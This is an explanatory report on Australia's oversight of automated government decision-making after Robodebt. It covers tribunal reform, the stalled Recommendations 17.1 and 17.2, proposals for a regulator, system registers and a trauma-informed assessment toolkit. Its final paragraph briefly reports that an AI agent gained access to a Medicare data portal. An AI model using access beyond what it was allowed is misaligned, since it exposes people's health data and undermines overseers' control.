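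Parliament addressed part of this in 2024, when it replaced the Administrative Appeals Tribunal with the Administrative Review Tribunal. The new tribunal can publish anonymised reasons from social security cases and refer important cases to a senior panel, whose rulings most other members must consider. Its president must tell ministers and agencies about systemic problems. An agency can therefore no longer keep a loss hidden just by not appealing.

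Carney tests these reforms by imagining a new automated welfare scheme with all of Robodebt's features except its illegality. He also suggests a variant that runs on machine learning or a large language model. He then traces how a complaint would move through the reformed system.

People affected by a decision must first discover that automation might be the cause. Under the privacy amendment, they may learn that an agency uses automation, but not how it works. Agencies have complied unevenly with their duty to publish AI statements. If ministers keep the crucial details in Cabinet documents, the exemption that the government declined to repeal still protects those details from disclosure.

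Individuals can also challenge decisions at the tribunal, which charges nothing for social security cases and can replace a wrong decision. But they still have to complete an internal review, for which the department allows itself 49 days and sometimes takes much longer. The legal meaning of "decision" also remains narrow. Carney sees no reason to expect many more people to get through this process than did under Robodebt.

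If someone wins, the tribunal has to recognise that the error affects others and refer it. The affected agency then has three months to report what it has done. Much depends on how the tribunal uses its discretion. By the end of July 2025 it had published about 100 social security decisions, although it had finalised 4,358 such cases by the end of June. It also no longer holds public hearings at the second level of social security review.

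The last step is for the government to fix the scheme, and nothing compels it to do so. Carney contrasts two responses to rulings about how agencies allocate earnings to payment periods. After a 2024 tribunal decision, Australian officials suspended the recovery of affected debts reasonably quickly. The British government refused to change Universal Credit, its main working-age benefit, saying that rebuilding the system would cost too much. Delay does more harm when decisions are automated, because wrong decisions accumulate much faster.

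Carney calls the result "worrying". His test is demanding because removing the illegality also removes the argument that finally defeated Robodebt in court. His argument concerns how institutions would behave, and it cannot establish how likely failure is. He is also an associate of ADM+S, so his agreement with much of the joint submission is not independent confirmation. But the early record supports him on one point. The 2024 ruling on earnings became the new tribunal's first systemic referral that December, and the Administrative Review Council, the advisory body that could have investigated, declined to hold an inquiry in March 2025.

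By his reasoning, individual review can restore one person's money and, under the new rules, expose a fault to people who might act on it, but it is poorly suited to stopping a scheme on Robodebt's scale.

### Recommendation 17.1 since 2023

When the government accepted Recommendation 17.1 in November 2023, it committed only to considering legislation. A year later it opened a consultation. In its reply to the Attorney-General's Department, the Law Council of Australia said it was imperative to develop a framework. Officials spoke with 46 organisations and received more than 40 formal submissions before and shortly after the consultation closed in January 2025.

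Carney credits the consultation paper with recognising that the legal meaning of "decision" needed reconsidering, but his main complaint is that it neglected monitoring and enforcement. He and six other researchers had made the same criticism in ADM+S's *Call for a more comprehensive regulatory framework for automated decision-making* (2025), a submission separate from the one Sleep co-wrote. They also wanted preventive controls, so that protection would not depend on people complaining after harm had occurred.

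Progress then slowed. In August 2025 the Attorney-General's Department was still "considering the development of a consistent framework" (*Automated Decision-Making Reform*, 2025). The government also dropped its plan for standalone AI legislation with mandatory guardrails, which Weatherall and colleagues had supported as a way to bind public agencies.

In July 2026 ministers promised to develop a framework for automated decisions in federal agencies, led by the Attorney-General. Carolino's *Australia lists consumer protection and a digital duty of care as AI safety priorities* (2026) describes the framework as one of the government's AI safety priorities, alongside privacy and workplace safety. It is therefore unclear whether the framework will be limited to AI, which would exclude a system like Robodebt. Carney thought the announcement more promising than what came before, but too short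 on detail to justify much optimism.

Chaney introduced her own bill on 7 September 2026. It would require agencies to disclose where they use automation, give people a right to a fast review, and ensure that a human can override high-risk decisions. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* reported at the time that the government had still not committed to safeguards. This overlooks the July promise, though the article is right that the promise had produced no law. In the article, Patricia Sparrow, head of the older people's organisation COTA Australia, criticised the government for using automated systems now while "promising to work out the rules tomorrow".

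OPAX, a site that tracks parliamentary business, includes a machine-written summary of the bill in its entry *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026). According to the summary, the bill would generally prevent agencies from automating discretionary judgements, require a risk assessment before they automate other significant actions, and entitle people to a meaningful explanation. These provisions address several of the failures in Robodebt and aged care. They would not stop Parliament from authorising a harsh rule in another Act, because the bill regulates automation that other laws permit.

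The bill was still before the House of Representatives in late November, with no recorded vote. Four of the five other bills that OPAX lists under Chaney's name have dropped off the House's agenda. The government's own framework is therefore more likely to lead to a law, but the government has not yet introduced a bill.

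## Who should check automated decisions, and what they need to see

A tribunal reviews only the decisions that people appeal, whereas an auditor could check a rule before an agency applied it to hundreds of thousands of people. This is the main argument for the oversight body that the Commission asked the government to consider in Recommendation 17.2. But Robodebt continued despite scrutiny by the Ombudsman and the privacy regulator, and a similar body could fail in the same way.

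### A regulator, the Ombudsman or the departments

Weatherall and colleagues want a coordinating body that can set requirements for AI and automation across federal agencies and monitor whether agencies meet them. They suggest that federal policy is weak because nobody in government has the legal power, the expertise and the willingness to impose anything stronger. They say the Digital Transformation Agency only advises, while the Ombudsman can investigate agencies but cannot direct how they use AI. Canada's stricter rules rest on powers held by its Treasury, while those in the United States rested on an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. Weatherall and colleagues think Australia may need an Act of Parliament, which would be harder to undo.

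The more ambitious idea of an AI commission with the "final word" on government use comes from an earlier submission by Weatherall, Fraser and Snoswell, which Sleep did not co-write. The October 2024 submission quotes it with approval and also warns against putting all the expertise in one place, because departments already have a good deal of it.

Officials inside a department are often the best informed checkers but the least independent. DSS's own lawyers were the first to see the problem with averaging, but they could not stop it. Weatherall and colleagues object that the 2024 AI policy allowed an agency to name many accountable officials, which makes it unclear who is responsible, and required those officials to report new high-risk uses but not existing ones. The Ombudsman does not answer to the department under investigation, and a statutory regulator would not either. The Ombudsman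 also receives complaints directly from the public, while a new regulator would have to arrange access to them.

The best reason to create a specialist regulator is that it could recruit people who know how to test a machine-learning model. Such technical skill would have made less difference to Robodebt, where the Ombudsman's staff could read the business rules but lacked legal knowledge and an honest account of the legal advice.

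A regulator would need at least the Ombudsman's power to compel answers, and the confidence to use it early. Departmental officials are in a weaker position when a system crosses agency boundaries, as DSS staff were when they relied on what Mark Withnell told them.

None of these watchdogs could stop the scheme. The trade publication BTW Media makes this a central point in its reconstruction of Robodebt. It proposes that an agency bring together the share of cases that rely on averaging, the rate of non-response, the gap between first and reviewed debts, tribunal results, complaints, and unresolved legal advice. The agency would have to suspend the rule once these passed a set threshold. DHS had some of this information very early, from its 2014 analysis and 2015 pilots.

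A power to halt a welfare system needs limits, because switching off the software could also stop people's payments. A regulator could instead suspend only the harmful step, such as raising or recovering debts, while benefits continued. The Ombudsman is not well suited to this job, because an office that had approved a system, or let it continue, would later have to investigate complaints about its own judgement. It would probably be better to have a regulator that sets standards and can order a suspension, an Ombudsman who investigates, and departmental officials who are legally required to tell both what they know.

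### Systems that nobody has fully listed

Any of these bodies would need to know which systems exist. Sleep's most direct evidence concerns this point and comes from two surveys she carried out with other researchers.

In *Mapping ADM in Australian social services*, Sleep, Coco and Henman (2022) wrote case studies of 29 automated systems used in housing, disability support, child protection and other family services, and welfare payments and job services. They worked in 2021 and 2022 from publicly available information. Most of the systems used machine learning, although in a significant minority of cases the team could not tell. The most common function was combining and matching data, which was also the starting point of Robodebt. Only the federal government used such systems for compliance and debt prevention. Nineteen of the 29 were self-service, so members of the public had to enter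 data and watch for mistakes themselves.

The team found 29 systems, but the number in use could be far higher because it could only count those that an agency, journalist or researcher had described in public. The proportions are also uncertain, since agencies have more reason to publicise a tool that helps people get a service than one that looks for debts. Sleep and colleagues concluded that there was a "desperate need for further mapping".

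The second survey covered state and local government in New South Wales. Sleep was one of its eight authors, and the state's Ombudsman supported it and reported on it to the state parliament in March 2024. According to Weatherall and colleagues, in 2023 the team sent questionnaires to public servants, searched the published material of every department, agency and council, and interviewed officials for a small set of case studies.

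Seventy-seven state departments and agencies replied to the questionnaire and reported 136 automated systems, including those in development, on trial or planned. Sixty per cent of these departments and agencies used such systems or intended to. Their plans would increase the number in use by about half within three years. Only 35 of the 128 councils in New South Wales at the time replied. Of those, 40 per cent used or planned to use automation, and they reported another 77 systems, none in rural councils. The most common type of system was a structured decision-making tool, which guides an official through a judgement without replacing the official.

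A survey like this depends on someone in each agency knowing the answer. Even with high-level government support, the researchers found it extremely difficult to identify the right people to ask, and they could not tell whether agencies had assigned anyone to keep track of automation. Officials may also fail to recognise ordinary software as automation. Services Australia had used speech recognition to route telephone calls for more than five years, but people generally did not think of it as AI. Searching websites avoids non-response but finds only what agencies choose to publish, and the state Ombudsman noted that agencies published this information inconsistently. The Ombudsman agreed with the researchers that voluntary reporting would not be enough.

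Even an accurate list can go out of date without anyone buying new software. Many of the systems in New South Wales were technically capable of running without a person, so an agency could remove the official from the process by changing a setting. The public and senior managers might not notice.

American figures give a rough idea of how much a search of public material can miss. In 2020 researchers used such material to find 157 uses of AI across 142 federal bodies. By September 2023 a mandatory government inventory listed 710. Some of the difference must be growth over three years, but some is presumably systems the earlier search could not find. An official body can also get far more replies to a survey. When Britain's National Audit Office surveyed government bodies about AI in late 2023, 98 per cent responded.

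Australia's federal government may have a partial list of its own. The Digital Transformation Agency surveyed federal agencies about automated decisions in 2023, but had not published the results by October 2024.

A register would have to cover more than AI, unlike the American one. Listing only the names of systems would have done little about Robodebt, since the press soon made it public anyway. To be useful to an auditor, each entry would need to include the legal advice behind the system, its business rules, and how often a review changes the outcome.

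### The trauma-informed toolkit

Sleep has also worked on a trauma-informed way of assessing individual automated systems. The assessment checks how a system is likely to affect people who have lived through trauma, both before and during its use. Between 57 and 75 per cent of Australians experience at least one traumatic event, according to Maitra, Sleep and colleagues (2025) in *AI is being used in social services*.

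Trauma can affect how a person deals with an official years later. Weatherall and colleagues explain that someone who shuts down under stress may not send essential documents in time, while someone who reacts angrily may be excluded from a service. Robodebt was especially dangerous for people who shut down, because DHS treated a lack of response as grounds for averaging their income.

Suvradip Maitra, Sleep, Suzanna Fay and Paul Henman developed the toolkit described in *Building a trauma-informed algorithmic assessment toolkit* (2024) by combining principles from trauma-informed care with case studies of harm caused by AI, and by holding design workshops with people who provide social services. Its design therefore draws less directly on the experience of people who receive those services.

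A University of Queensland summary from February 2026 defines the toolkit's five principles. Safety means protecting people's physical, emotional and psychological wellbeing. Trust and transparency means telling people clearly how and why a system operates. Empowerment and choice means giving them meaningful control, and collaboration means involving them in design, delivery and evaluation. Intersectionality means considering how a person's several identities affect their experience of trauma and recovery.

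The first version turned these principles into 100 questions. Nickels (2024), in *Novel algorithmic assessment toolkit to guide the development of AI systems*, gives two examples: whether service users know that an algorithm is involved, and whether they can choose to deal with a human. Other questions cover whether users helped to design the system and can opt out. An organisation can start with a ten-question assessment, then take a longer one organised by type of service or technology. It can do this when it first has the idea for a system, during design, development and piloting, and after the system is running.

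In a 2024 conference talk, *Introducing a trauma informed assessment tool for evaluators*, Sleep contrasted the toolkit's five principles with the usual concerns of AI assessment, such as bias, fairness and accuracy. She called those concerns "deficit based", because they focus on faults, and the principles "needs and strengths based". In the submission she co-wrote, the practical reason for the distinction is that a housing system could be free of statistical bias and still leave people with no choice except to use it or become homeless.

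An invented case shows how the principles might apply to a Robodebt notice, though the team's own assessment of the scheme may differ. A woman leaves a violent partner in 2014, and in 2017 DHS writes to her about work she did in 2012. Safety would require DHS to confirm her address before posting the letter, since her former partner may still live at the old one. Transparency would require a plain statement that, if she does not reply, DHS will assume she earned the same amount every fortnight. For her to have any choice, the letter would need the telephone number that staff deliberately left off. Collaboration would require having people who had been on benefits read a draft. To take account of intersectionality, someone would ask whether she had left her payslips behind when she fled, and whether DHS should get the records from her employer itself.

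Only that last change would also have fixed the legal fault. DHS could have made all the others and still demanded money she did not owe. Something similar happened after the Ombudsman's 2017 report. DHS wrote clearer letters and offered more support, as BTW Media recounts, but it kept using averages for another two years.

There is little evidence so far of how well the toolkit works. The researchers tried it on Robodebt, on a child-protection screening tool in Allegheny County in the United States, and on Tessa, a chatbot that gave harmful weight-loss advice to people with eating disorders. They already knew that each had caused harm or controversy, so the exercise could not show whether the toolkit's questions would reveal a problem nobody had noticed. In February 2025 the team was about to pilot an online version within organisations, and a year later it was still looking for organisations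 to take part. A June 2026 conference paper, *Paper, pixels, and play*, describes versions on paper, on screen and as a game. Its findings are about how each format affects discussion and participation. The published work does not yet include results from a live service.

The toolkit is also voluntary, and organisations can run the assessment themselves. This is reasonable for a charity that wants to avoid hurting its clients, but it would not have restrained officials who were already concealing how their scheme worked. A regulator could fix this by requiring an assessment and checking the answers against complaints and review results.

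### Culture and enforceable duties

In its November 2023 response, published by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, the government agreed with Holmes's warning that culture is set from the top and added that her recommendations alone could not prevent another Robodebt. Darren O'Donovan, an administrative law scholar at La Trobe University, has warned against relying on cultural fixes and non-binding assurances.

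Some commitments in the government's response are easier to check than others. When it accepted the recommendation that Services Australia design its processes around the people it serves, the government cited a "vision" of reliable and accessible services, which a recipient cannot enforce. In answer to another recommendation, it said Services Australia would write down the criteria for excluding any group of people from debt activity, which is much easier to check.

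Events since then mostly support O'Donovan. In the same response, ministers promised to put humans "back at the centre" of human services. Within months, the government decided to stop aged care assessors from overriding their algorithm. The ministers had strong political reasons to mean what they promised, but the promise did not bind the people designing the next system.

Holmes's point still holds, because Robodebt also broke binding law. A duty works only if someone is willing to invoke it, and staff who fear their managers may not be. But enforceable duties can also help change a culture. An official under pressure to withhold a document can refuse more easily if the law requires them to hand it over. Holmes evidently saw the value of such rules, since her recommendations led to the government's plan to impose statutory duties on officials who deal with the Ombudsman.

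This part of the reform has moved furthest. The government promised the Ombudsman more money and stronger powers, and introduced a bill on oversight in 2024. Two years after the Commission reported, the Australian Council of Social Service credited the government with strengthening those powers, according to Open Forum's *Key Robodebt RC recommendations still not implemented two years on*. But in the aged care dispute, the Ombudsman could urge the department to restore human overrides but could not order it to do so.

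The government has made much less progress on Recommendation 17.2. In 2023 it agreed to consider a statutory agency to audit automated decisions, as iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reported. A year later it announced that it had fully implemented 28 of the Commission's recommendations. According to BTW Media, the government's March 2026 update still listed work on the automation framework and on auditing as ongoing. In September Kate Chaney told Parliament that the government had implemented neither 17.1 nor 17.2. The Medical Republic reports that her bill would implement both. Chaney described 17.2 as a commitment to establish a monitoring body, but the government had agreed only to consider one.

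In November 2026 the government proposed a dedicated AI regulator with "significant penalties", after an AI agent gained access to a Medicare data portal. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) attributes the breach to OpenAI. The regulator could become the body that Weatherall and colleagues asked for if its powers cover government agencies and non-AI software.
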